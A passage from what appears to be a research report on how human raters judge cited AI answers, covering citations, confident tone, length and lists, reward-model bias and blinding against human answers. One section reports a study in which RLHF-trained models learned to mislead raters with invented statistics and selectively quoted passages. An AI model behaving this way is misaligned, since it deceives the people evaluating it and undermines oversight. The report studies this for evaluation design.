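Information about sources can therefore change a choice between two answers. But the notice on the worse answer is close to a warning label, and it may have influenced workers more than the citations on the better one did. Workers also always saw the plain pair first, so some may have taken the new information as a cue to switch. The effect also depended on the question. On matters of taste, some workers dismissed sources altogether, and one wrote that "sources are not needed for subjective questions".

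None of these studies shows that adding citations to an unchanged answer wins it more votes. The claim is plausible, and the Search Arena votes are consistent with it, but the researchers' votes suggest it doesn't hold for everyone.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment that pairs each answer with a fixed rival and shows different voters the same answer with no citations, accurate citations or irrelevant ones. Hou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LLM judges, corrupting the references but leaving the answer's text unchanged, but they did not repeat it with people.

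Such a test would need a lot of votes. If accurate citations raised an answer's share of the vote from 50% to 55%, about 1,600 votes for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If irrelevant citations raised it to only 53%, detecting the gap between accurate and irrelevant citations would take almost 10,000 votes for each version. A small study may therefore find no difference between the two even when there is one.

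### How often do people look?

False citations can lose an answer votes only if somebody notices them, and few people seem to check. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants had to hover over a small citation number to see its web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Among participants who saw one citation per answer, 24 of 96 checked at least once during the experiment, compared with 59 of 101 among those who saw five.

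Even these figures probably overstate how much people checked. Hovering reveals only an address, so a participant who hovered still had not read the page. Some may have hovered by accident, which is more likely with five citation numbers on the screen than with one.

Participants also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. Checking may have exposed bad citations, but people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it.

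Li and Aral counted all clicks on each page, including those on the rating questions. People who saw references made about 0.33 more clicks per page than people who saw the same answer without them, or about one click for every three answers if every extra click was on a reference. They also spent about six seconds longer on the page, which is not long enough to read much of a source.

Participants in both studies were paid and had no personal stake in the answers. Someone with a medical worry might check the citations more often than they did, while someone comparing two chatbots for fun might check them less.

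### Do false citations work as well as true ones?

Li and Aral's experiment supports a narrower claim than the one they make, that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". For seven of the nine questions, they made a second version of the answer, replacing one reference and leaving any others unchanged. The new link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant saw the altered answer for three of the seven questions and the original for the other four.

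The bad reference lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.01, so a single bad reference probably lowered trust by less than having references raised it. Most of this evidence concerns broken links, which look normal until someone clicks on them. For the two irrelevant pages, the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.12, so the loss could be larger than the benefit of having references. The experiment also did not measure trust in an answer whose references are all false.

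Ding and colleagues showed some participants answers with only irrelevant citations, each taken from an earlier participant's question, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax. The "valid" citations were the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer. They were likely to be on topic, but nobody had checked that they supported the answer.

In their main analysis, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, so random citations still raised it by about 0.13 points, a third of the gain from valid citations. In their abstract, the researchers write that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the only direct test they report between random citations and none is limited to answers whose citations people had checked. In that test, people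 trusted answers with random citations no more than answers without citations.

Much of the 0.27-point drop may come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. Valid and random citations looked identical until a participant hovered over them, which participants did for only a tenth of the answers. To explain the whole drop, each discovery of a random citation would have had to lower the rating by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations, and people did not trust later answers less after checking a random citation. If chance does explain much of the drop, random citations did about as well as valid ones among people who didn't check them.

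The claim that false citations work as well as true ones is the least certain of the three. It is almost bound to hold when readers see only a number or a link and don't open it, because true and false citations then look the same. The results are more encouraging when readers can see some of the evidence.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (November 2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about data. Each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations. Here, citations helped people tell true claims from false ones, which a bare link can do only if they open it.

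Showing evidence can also lower trust overall. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for scholarly questions that sets an answer's claims beside the evidence for them. In a test, 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they relied on its answers about as much, possibly because they had little time to edit what the model had written. A hurried rater in a preference task could likewise notice that the evidence is weak and vote for the answer anyway.

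## Do raters favour confident, long or polished answers over correct ones?

GopherCite's free-text instructions told raters that "convincing answers are better". Whether this is good advice depends on what raters can check. Here are two invented answers to "How long does it take to form a habit?"

> Firm answer: It takes exactly 21 days to form a habit. The surgeon Maxwell Maltz showed this in 1960, when he found that his patients needed three weeks to get used to a new face. The brain treats any new habit in the same way.

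> Loose answer: It varies a lot. In a 2010 study, a typical volunteer took about 66 days to feel that a new daily routine was automatic, but individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days.

The loose answer is much closer to the truth. Maltz was giving his impression of surgical patients, and he didn't study habits.

The argument for the advice is that answers usually convince people by giving reasons, which a rater can check. The firm answer names a person, a year and a number, so anyone could discover with a few minutes of searching that the claim doesn't hold up. "It depends on the person" would give the rater nothing to look up. Rewarding convincing answers encourages systems to make specific claims.

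The objection is that GopherCite's raters had no search engine. Names, years and numbers look like proof to someone who can't look them up, even when they prove nothing, and a confident answer also gives a clearer conclusion.

Showing raters the evidence only partly solves this. WebGPT's contractors could see the quoted passages, but Nakano and colleagues found it "challenging for labelers to spot subtle hallucinations", so the researchers did not directly test whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 when answering ELI5 questions. Most of WebGPT's hallucinations were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, which can sound just like the correct sentences around them. Nakano and colleagues also worried that people would rely on the answers too much, partly because citations made them look authoritative.

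### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confident wording. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

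| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers underreported errors in all three versions, most of all when the answers sounded confident. The cautious answers drew the most complaints even though they contained the fewest errors. They tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could contain errors.

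These raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of answers, which rewarded working quickly. Typical earnings of more than £13 an hour imply that they spent less than three minutes on a pair, which left little time for checking.

The researchers' own figures are rough. If they split their 300 checks evenly among the five versions (the other two varied how difficult the language was), each figure is based on about 60 answers, and the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The fall in reported errors from 4.3% to 2.2% comes from a larger sample. Difficult language had no significant effect on how many factual errors crowd workers reported, so a confident tone seems to matter more here.

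Raters also gave higher marks to answers that sounded assertive. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assured.

An attention check in the same paper suggests why tone could affect judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factually accurate, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have lowered their accuracy ratings. A good impression, including one created by a confident tone, might raise them in the same way.

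### Training on approval makes errors harder to catch

Tone could have a larger effect when developers train a system to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after such training. The method they used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the standard way to adjust a model so that it scores well with a reward model.

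In the reading task, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering saw a passage of nearly 4,000 words, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read the whole passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

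| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

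The trained models were barely more likely to be right, but people approved of their answers more often. In the reading task, after the model was trained on people's verdicts, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so the model's argument was worse than no help. The second row is the closest to this report's subject because its reward model was trained on people's choices between two answers.

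Wen and colleagues read the model's arguments from before and after training. Before training, its wrong arguments were often easy to recognise as wrong. In one, the model started by defending option A and finished by defending option B. After training, the wrong arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence looked more relevant. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics presented as quotations. A rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which even raters who went back to the passage found hard to dismiss.

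This weakens the argument for using "convincing" as a criterion. Before training, convincing arguments were more likely to be correct, because wrong ones tended to be visibly flawed. Training removed much of that connection, so "convincing" may be tolerable for comparing systems that nobody has trained to be convincing, but a poor criterion to train on.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters spent at least as long on the trained model's answers. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters got worse, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct, it improved at the task and misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

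It is harder to say how large the effect would be today. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger model is wrong less often, but its wrong answers are probably better argued. Raters also judged one answer at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the other answer might contradict the false claim and prompt the rater to look again, unless both answers contain the same mistake.

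### Do longer answers win?

The relationship between answer length and raters' preferences differs across the three sets of votes on cited answers. Miroyan and colleagues report a coefficient for Search Arena, and Hou and colleagues report percentage-point changes for SciArena and ResearchQA.

| Votes | Reported effect of a longer answer | What it means for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all requests | Coefficient of 0.334 | A one-unit lead in length raises the chance of winning to 58.3% |
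| Search Arena, requests for a specific fact | Coefficient of 0.156 | A one-unit lead raises it to 53.9% |
| SciArena | −1.2 points, not significant | Little or no change |
| ResearchQA | +21.4 points | A lead of one standard deviation raises it to roughly 71% |

The units differ, so the table doesn't show that length matters more in ResearchQA than in Search Arena.

On Search Arena, answer length had a larger coefficient than the number of citations (0.209). The length coefficient was smaller for factual requests, which makes sense because someone who wants a date or a price needs only a short reply. The systems' answers averaged 168 words for factual requests and 393 for requests for analysis.

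The striking ResearchQA result comes from a small set of votes on a single pair of models. If one model tended to write longer answers and was also better for other reasons, the estimated effect of length would include some of that other advantage. The SciArena analysis avoids this problem by controlling for each system's general strength. There, a lead of one standard deviation in unique content (what one answer says that the other does not) raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. SciArena's voters apparently valued extra content but were indifferent to extra length.

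Other differences between the studies could matter too. SciArena removes formatting, which may make long answers tiring to read. Hou and colleagues mention differences in the voters and in how each project collected its votes.

LLM judges can favour longer answers even where people don't. In ResearchQA, three of the four models that Hou and colleagues tested preferred longer answers, by 5.9 to 11.2 points. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly preferred longer answers in SciArena, where the human voters had no preference for length. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, was the exception in both datasets.

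### Is there a point where more detail stops helping?

GopherCite's instructions said that detailed answers were better "but only up to a point", which implies that preference rises with length and then falls. The analyses of the three sets of votes couldn't show this pattern because both teams fitted a straight line to length. A straight line can show whether longer answers do better or worse on average, but not whether medium-length answers do best.

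A designer could look for a turning point by adding a squared term to the Bradley–Terry score. Suppose L is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and the fitted score is:

score = s + 0.6 × L − 0.1 × L²

With these invented numbers, length adds 0.5 to an answer's score at 100 words, 0.9 at 300 and 0.5 at 500. The 300-word answer would beat either of the others about 60% of the time, and the other two would split the votes evenly. If the three pairings were equally common, a straight-line analysis would show no effect of length.

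SciArena's result could therefore hide a point beyond which people stop preferring longer answers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it. Search Arena's length coefficient is smaller for factual requests, which suggests that the right length depends on the question, but the coefficient is still positive.

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores for single answers without citations rose with length until repetition became a problem. This partly supports the instruction, but it may show that people tire of repetition, not that they can have too much new detail. Cited answers to hard questions could be much longer before their scores stopped rising.

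### Lists, jargon and padding

In real answers, length and layout are mixed up with content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated them by rewriting. They took 100 questions for each of five features and had a language model exaggerate that feature in an answer:

- length, by adding wordy phrases
- structure, by turning the answer into a list
- jargon, by replacing plain words with technical ones
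- sycophancy, by agreeing with and flattering the user
- vagueness, by replacing specific claims with many general ones

The language model then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting applied to both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

On average, the features counted slightly against an answer (a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices). People didn't generally reward padding that added no information, so longer answers on Search Arena may have won because they contained more information. But the answers in this study had no citations, and padding is easier to spot when comparing two versions of the same answer than when comparing two independent answers.

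Lists were an exception, and people mostly preferred them. In a separate sample of 2,500 human choices from an existing training set, people chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time.

The evidence from GopherCite's comparison with Reddit is much vaguer. Menick and colleagues report that "structure" often decided raters' votes, but they don't define the term or give a count. Many GopherCite answers combined a short claim with a quotation introduced by words such as "According to the page", a pattern Reddit users would be unlikely to use. Raters may have been reacting to that pattern, the order of the ideas or the paragraphing.

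In a side experiment on the ordinary chat page, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. For requests to process a text, the version without search did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). They noticed that this version often used headings and lists.

Raters may have good reason to prefer a list. Numbered steps, for example, are easier to follow while descaling a kettle. But a list can make an argument harder to follow, because it drops the words that connect one point to the next.

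### What does a reward model learn from these votes?

A reward model is trained on the two answers and the vote, but not the rater's reasons, so it learns to rely on whatever in the text predicts the vote. If complete answers tend to win and also tend to be long, the model can use length as a proxy for completeness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran their rewritten pairs through four reward models and three LLM judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The five features had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

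The training data offers a partial explanation. In the sample of 2,500 human choices, an answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without it. This pattern is weak and may exist only because experts both use technical terms and write good answers. A reward model can learn it and then favour answers where the jargon adds nothing. Raters may also fail to penalise vagueness, because they can rarely show that a very general statement is false.

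Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers amplifies a small bias in the scores. Suppose a system writes 64 answers to a question, and half of them contain a list. A reward model's scores for them follow a bell curve, with a bonus for lists that makes a random answer with a list outscore a random one without a list 64% of the time. The highest-scoring answer will then contain a list about 77% of the time, because the top scores are close together and a small bonus often decides which answer comes first.

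GopherCite's reward model also did not receive the text surrounding a quotation, so it could learn to recognise persuasive evidence but could not detect whether the source retracted it in the next paragraph.

Its scores did help identify supported answers. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of ELI5 questions with the lowest scores, the share of its remaining answers that raters found both plausible and supported rose from 67% to more than 80%. But these raters also saw only the quotation, so they couldn't tell whether it was taken out of context.

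The same difficulty affects any system that a team both trains and tests on votes. Raters preferred WebGPT's best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Some of that gain was probably real, given WebGPT's results on TruthfulQA, but we can't tell from the win rate how much came from better answers and how much from more persuasive ones. Wen and colleagues could separate the two only because their tasks had answer keys.

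### Matching the lengths

The simplest remedy is to compare answers of similar length. Before comparing GopherCite with Reddit, Menick and colleagues kept only Reddit answers between 316 and 1,313 characters long, the range that covered the middle 90% of GopherCite's answers. One answer could still be four times as long as another, and GopherCite's claims remained shorter than the Reddit answers on average.

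Asking both systems for about 150 words would match the lengths of their answers more closely. However, the comparison would not test whether a system can judge how long an answer each question needs, which is part of writing a good answer. It would also favour a system that pads short answers well over one that stops once it has answered the question. A fixed length is most useful when the designer wants to compare accuracy or sourcing and already plans to limit the length of the finished product's answers.

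### Adjusting for length and style

A designer can instead leave the answers unchanged and add terms for length, lists or headings to the Bradley–Terry model. The adjusted scores estimate how the systems would compare if their answers were alike in these respects.

But adjusting for length can remove a real advantage. Suppose system A's raw score is 0.5 higher than system B's, so A wins 62% of the time. A's answers are also one unit longer on average, and the coefficient for length is 0.334, as on Search Arena. The adjustment reduces A's lead to 0.166 and its predicted win rate to 54%. This is fair if A was padding its answers, but it penalises A for being thorough if the answers were longer because they covered an exception that B left out. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell from the adjusted score which one applies.

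Hou and colleagues' measure of unique content helps the model credit extra material without crediting extra words. But it doesn't check whether the extra material is true or relevant, so a paragraph of invented detail would count in full. The effect of length also varied too much on Search Arena for a single coefficient to be adequate. Applying the overall coefficient of 0.334 to every request would correct answers to factual requests by about twice as much as the votes on those requests justify.

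Publishing both the raw and the length-adjusted ranking is therefore safer. If a system leads in both, the length of its answers probably doesn't explain its success. If it leads only in the raw ranking, somebody has to read a sample of its winning answers and see what the extra words contain.

Adjusting a ranking has no effect on a reward model that has already learned to favour length. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by training them further on rewritten pairs in which the version that exaggerated a feature, such as length or lists, always lost. On average, the share of the models' choices that went against the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still about a third. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models kept about the same scores on RewardBench, a general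 test of reward models. The method could also overcorrect. If lists always lose in the extra training, the reward model may start to reject them even where numbered steps would help.

### Rewarding justified doubt

The wording of the criterion can change too. A designer could replace "convincing answers are better" with something like this:

> Prefer the answer whose confidence fits its evidence. Mark an answer down if it sounds more certain than its evidence allows or hedges without giving a reason, but not for uncertainty that it explains.

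None of these studies tested such an instruction. The low ratings for cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence against it, because that experiment told the models to answer as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and offered to explain ordinary gin instead. Raters had good reason to dislike that reply. The loose answer about habits is also uncertain, but it says how much people differ and where the figures come from.

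The new wording helps only if raters can see the evidence. If the screen quotes both sources, a rater could notice that Maltz was writing about faces and that the firm answer claims too much. If it shows only titles and links, the rater would have to guess whether the certainty was justified, and might again rely on tone.

A reward model trained on the new criterion could learn to favour phrases such as "researchers disagree" even when researchers agree. The designer should therefore include plenty of questions with settled answers, such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun, so that raters also vote against unnecessary doubt.

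## How can a model's answer be compared fairly with a person's?

A designer can tell two systems to write in the same format but has less control over a person's answer. Someone on Reddit might write "think of it as a leaky bucket" and cite nothing, while a model writes three tidy paragraphs with numbered references. A rater may vote for the references or the tidiness and ignore the explanation. The rater may also guess which answer came from a machine and let that guess decide the vote.

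Presentation may be enough to reverse a result. In *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), human raters compared GPT-4's answers to 700 questions with two versions of human answers. One version was a list of short extracts from documents, and the other joined those extracts into a paragraph. Raters preferred the list to GPT-4's answer 13.7% of the time and the paragraph 59.1% of the time. The people who wrote the paragraphs could add information from the documents, so some of the gain may have come from better content.

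Readers' choices also depend on who they think wrote the text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and passages by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped ones. People were more likely to choose a passage when it was labelled "human". The effect was fairly small (0.277 on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium), and readers may care less about who wrote a factual explanation than about who wrote a story.

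Hiding the author from the rater is called blinding. Removing names is not enough if the format reveals who wrote the answer. DeepMind and OpenAI took opposite approaches to this problem when they compared their systems' answers with those of Reddit users.

### GopherCite: make the answers look alike

Menick and colleagues wanted both answers to be plain text with cited sources. This took seven steps:

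1. They kept only questions whose top-rated Reddit answer linked to a source. Links to other ELI5 posts didn't count, because answers with those links often made no sense on their own.
2. They dropped questions for which the top search results led to ELI5, so that GopherCite could not win by repeating a person's answer.
3. They dropped Reddit answers that the writer had later edited, since these often referred to other comments that the rater would not see. This may also have removed some answers whose writers had corrected a mistake.
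4. They kept only Reddit answers of 316 to 1,313 characters, which removed one-line replies and long essays.
5. They merged GopherCite's claim and quotation into one text, using a template picked at random. One template gave the claim, then "According to the page" with the title and quotation, and then the web address at the bottom.
6. They changed the citations in the Reddit answers to the same format.
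7. They stopped asking raters whether the evidence supported each answer, because the question no longer made sense without a separate box of evidence.

They drew 150 of the remaining questions at random and reported results for the 121 that had ratings for every version of the system. Raters preferred GopherCite's answer 42.9% of the time (plus or minus about seven points), counting a tie as half a win for each side.

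Besides ensuring that both answers had links, the first step changed how hard the test was for GopherCite. Reddit users who cite a source have probably made more effort than most, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining human answers were better than the ELI5 average, which made the test harder. But they also think the remaining questions were better posed and easier to answer from a source, which made it easier. They didn't measure which effect was larger.

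The last step removed GopherCite's main advantage from the test. The system was built to give a quotation that supports its claim, but raters no longer had to consider whether the quotation did so. The disguise was also incomplete, because the merged text still didn't read much like a Reddit post.

Menick and colleagues could skip most of this work for short factual questions because they used Natural Questions, a dataset in which people had already marked a short answer and the Wikipedia passage that contains it. The human answers were thus in the same format as GopherCite's, and GopherCite won 49.5% of the time. Reddit users don't write their answers in that format, so a designer who wants long human answers that match the model's format has to pay someone to write them.

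### WebGPT: take the citations away

Most Reddit answers have no citations, so Nakano and colleagues deleted all citations and references from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new contractors and gave them the minimal instructions. WebGPT won 69% of the time against Reddit answers, again with ties counted as half. Counted the same way, the system that Krishna, Roy and Iyyer had tested earlier that year won 23%.

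By deleting the citations, Nakano and colleagues could use ordinary ELI5 questions without having to select unusually good human answers. But they also tested WebGPT without the citations that set it apart from an ordinary language model. This could have hurt WebGPT, because raters couldn't see when a correct claim had a good source, or helped it, because they couldn't see when a wrong claim had a bad one.

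A high win rate against Reddit is also weak evidence that searching the web helped. Xu and colleagues asked experts to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 that could not search, and the experts preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time. By field, GPT-3 won 90% of the time in economics and in law, but 24% in history, where the human answers were the longest, at 356 words on average. These percentages are rough, because there were only 15 questions in history and 10 in each of the other fields. Still, a designer could probably raise or lower a model's score against people by changing the mix of subjects.

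### Four reasons to trust the 56% more

WebGPT's other human opponents were OpenAI's demonstrators, contractors who had answered questions using the same text-only browser. WebGPT beat them 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues considered this result more meaningful than the 69%, for four reasons:

- Fact-checking: both answers came with references.
- Objectivity: raters followed the detailed criteria.
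- Blinding: WebGPT and the demonstrators wrote in similar styles, while WebGPT's answers still looked different from Reddit answers after the citations were gone.
- Intent: people go to ELI5 for original, simple explanations, which were not what Nakano and colleagues wanted to measure. Many questions there also get only a few low-effort replies. The demonstrators knew what kind of answer OpenAI wanted and could put similar effort into each one.

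The third reason is the strongest. WebGPT had learned to write by imitating demonstrators, so its answers resembled theirs in style with almost no extra work. Reformatting Reddit posts could not make them as similar in style to WebGPT's answers.

The fourth reason is more debatable, because if people on ELI5 want a simple explanation, a test that ignores simplicity doesn't measure whether they would be happier with WebGPT.

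The comparison with demonstrators was also uneven because WebGPT's answer was the best of 64, picked by a reward model trained on votes from the same rating procedure. The demonstrator submitted one answer and had no such help in predicting what raters would like. Raters preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, which shows that WebGPT with this selection step slightly outperformed contractors working in an unusual browser. It doesn't show that WebGPT outperformed people who knew the subject, or even the same contractors with a normal browser.

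### Why 42.9% and 69% can't be ranked

Menick and colleagues warn against comparing GopherCite's win rates with WebGPT's. Both were measured against top Reddit answers to ELI5 questions, but the questions, raters and procedures all differed, so WebGPT's higher figure does not show that it was much better.

The choice of questions alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a hypothetical system beats careless Reddit answers 80% of the time and careful, sourced ones 40% of the time. If three quarters of the answers in a test are careless, the system wins 70% of comparisons (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). If the test includes only careful answers, the system wins 40%. GopherCite's test included only sourced answers, while WebGPT's did not.

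The other differences are harder to estimate. WebGPT's raters could look up claims in a search engine but saw no citations on its answers, while GopherCite's raters saw sources for both the model's and the person's answers but could not look anything up. Either arrangement might favour the model or the person, depending on how accurate each was, so a researcher cannot sensibly correct for these differences. To rank the two systems, the researcher would have to give them the same questions and show their answers to the same raters.

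Figures from within one test are safer to compare. In GopherCite's test, the underlying language model without special training won 30.4% or 35.8% of the time, depending on how the researchers obtained the quotation. The trained system improved on both figures, winning 42.9% of the time against the same opponents under the same rules.

### Writing human answers for the test

Most later studies use answers from paid writers instead of answers from Reddit. The designer can then control effort and format, but the result depends on how much time and material the writers had.

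Han and colleagues had professional annotators combine marked extracts from several documents into one answer, with a citation after each sentence. A separate team of linguists checked a sample of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 90% of the sampled answers were acceptable. The citations were only for this check, and the researchers removed them before anyone compared the answers. They also shuffled the order of each pair. Three raters judged each pair, mainly on whether the information was correct and relevant. The raters preferred the human answer to GPT-4's by 59.1% to 29.9%, with 11% ties.

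This is the clearest human win among these studies, but the writers had a large advantage. They saw all the relevant documents with the important parts marked, and they had to include every marked part. GPT-4 received only five passages of up to 100 words each, which a search program had picked and which might not contain the answer. The vote therefore depended on the search program as well as GPT-4's writing.

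Han and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which GPT-4 followed a similar procedure to the annotators, combining the extracts for 100 questions. Its answers included all the extracts 75.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people, and its citations were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 88.9%. This comparison is fairer in the material each side was given. But the judges were the linguists who had been checking the human answers for these same faults, so the human answers had already passed a similar check.

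(The figure that Han and colleagues give most prominence, a 41.3% win rate for the best model, comes from an LLM judge and not from people.)

*OpenScholar* (2024) introduces a system that searches scientific papers and writes answers with citations, and its comparison uses stronger human writers. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers answered 108 questions in their own fields, using ordinary search tools but no language models, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those of three systems.

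| System | System won | Tie | Expert won | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 281 |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 579 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 716 |

The experts' answers averaged 290 words. When *Nature* published the work in February 2026, the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reported that scientists preferred OpenScholar's response 51% of the time. Because some comparisons were ties, this was a clear lead: scientists preferred the small model's answers 50.8% of the time and the experts' 36.9%. Counting each tie as half a win, as in the WebGPT and GopherCite results, raises the model's share to 57%.

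The OpenScholar team chose to leave both answers in their original style and study the differences afterwards. One system's answers were longer, which could have influenced the experts, so the team had GPT-4o shorten them to about 333 words for 50 questions. Experts preferred the shortened answer or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. In a sample of 59 written explanations, raters mentioned coverage of the topic most often (29%) and citations least often (9%).

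Shortening a model's answer doesn't hide that a model wrote it. Twelve of the sixteen raters had also written answers for the study. They did not rate answers to their own questions, but they knew roughly what a colleague would write in an hour. The small model also cited about 22 papers per answer, while a person cited six. Many of the raters could probably have told which answers were the model's. It is unclear whether that helped or hurt OpenScholar.

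### Rewriting both answers in one style

A designer can also have a language model rewrite both answers in the same style. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) did this with research proposals that people and an AI system had written on the same topics, using the same template. In a small test, experts tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones and were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. One of the researchers read every rewritten human proposal to make sure nothing had been lost.

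Rewriting both answers with a language model is the most thorough blinding in any of these studies, but it may improve the person's answer more than the model's. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases and tended to find the paraphrases clearer. A clumsy human answer could therefore become much clearer, while a model's answer, which already reads like the paraphrases, would barely change. This is acceptable if the designer only wants to compare ideas, but if clarity is part of what makes an answer good, the rewriting removes a real difference.

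Rewriting a cited answer can also introduce claims that its sources don't support. Suppose a person writes that a drug "may slow" a disease and cites a small trial. If a rewriter shortens this to "slows", the citation no longer supports the sentence, and the rater will blame the person. Somebody would have to check each claim against its source again after the rewrite, which is a lot of work for long answers.

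### Did the blinding work?

Neither the GopherCite nor the WebGPT team reports asking raters to guess who wrote each answer, so it isn't clear how well they hid this from raters. Recent studies of other kinds of text have had mixed results. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four experts identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews many studies in which people did much worse. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts, and in another, 600 crowd workers could not tell the two apart.

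Removing the citations and evening out the wording may not stop an attentive reader from recognizing the model's answer. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them written by Claude, and correctly identified whether a person or a model had written 108 of them. The reader relied mostly on the order of each introduction's argument, which rewording the sentences would not change. The reader was trained in that kind of analysis, so an ordinary rater would probably do worse.

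It is sensible to ask raters which answer they think a person wrote. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a test in which 100 students saw an AI answer beside a real one from a question-and-answer site, without being told which was which. They chose the one that looked more human and, separately, the one they would like or endorse. Both questions were on the same page, which may have made students think about authorship when choosing the answer they preferred. Asking about authorship after raters choose the answer they prefer would avoid this for the first pair, but they would then expect the question on later pairs. It may be better to ask for all the guesses at the end, or to have a separate group make them.

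The threshold for concluding that readers can't tell a model's answer from a person's also needs care. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports that most of 32 clinicians did not consistently distinguish AI-written medical case reports from published ones. Each clinician judged five pairs and was counted as failing if they got three or fewer right. Someone guessing at random would fail 81% of the time, but someone who can spot the AI's report in 70% of pairs would still fail 47% of the time. It is more informative to count the correct guesses across all 160 pairs and compare the total with the 80 expected by chance.

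If raters are good at detecting the machine's answer, the designer can't rule out bias in their votes. Good detection doesn't prove bias, though, because a rater can recognise the machine's answer and prefer it on its merits.

### As users see them, or content alone?

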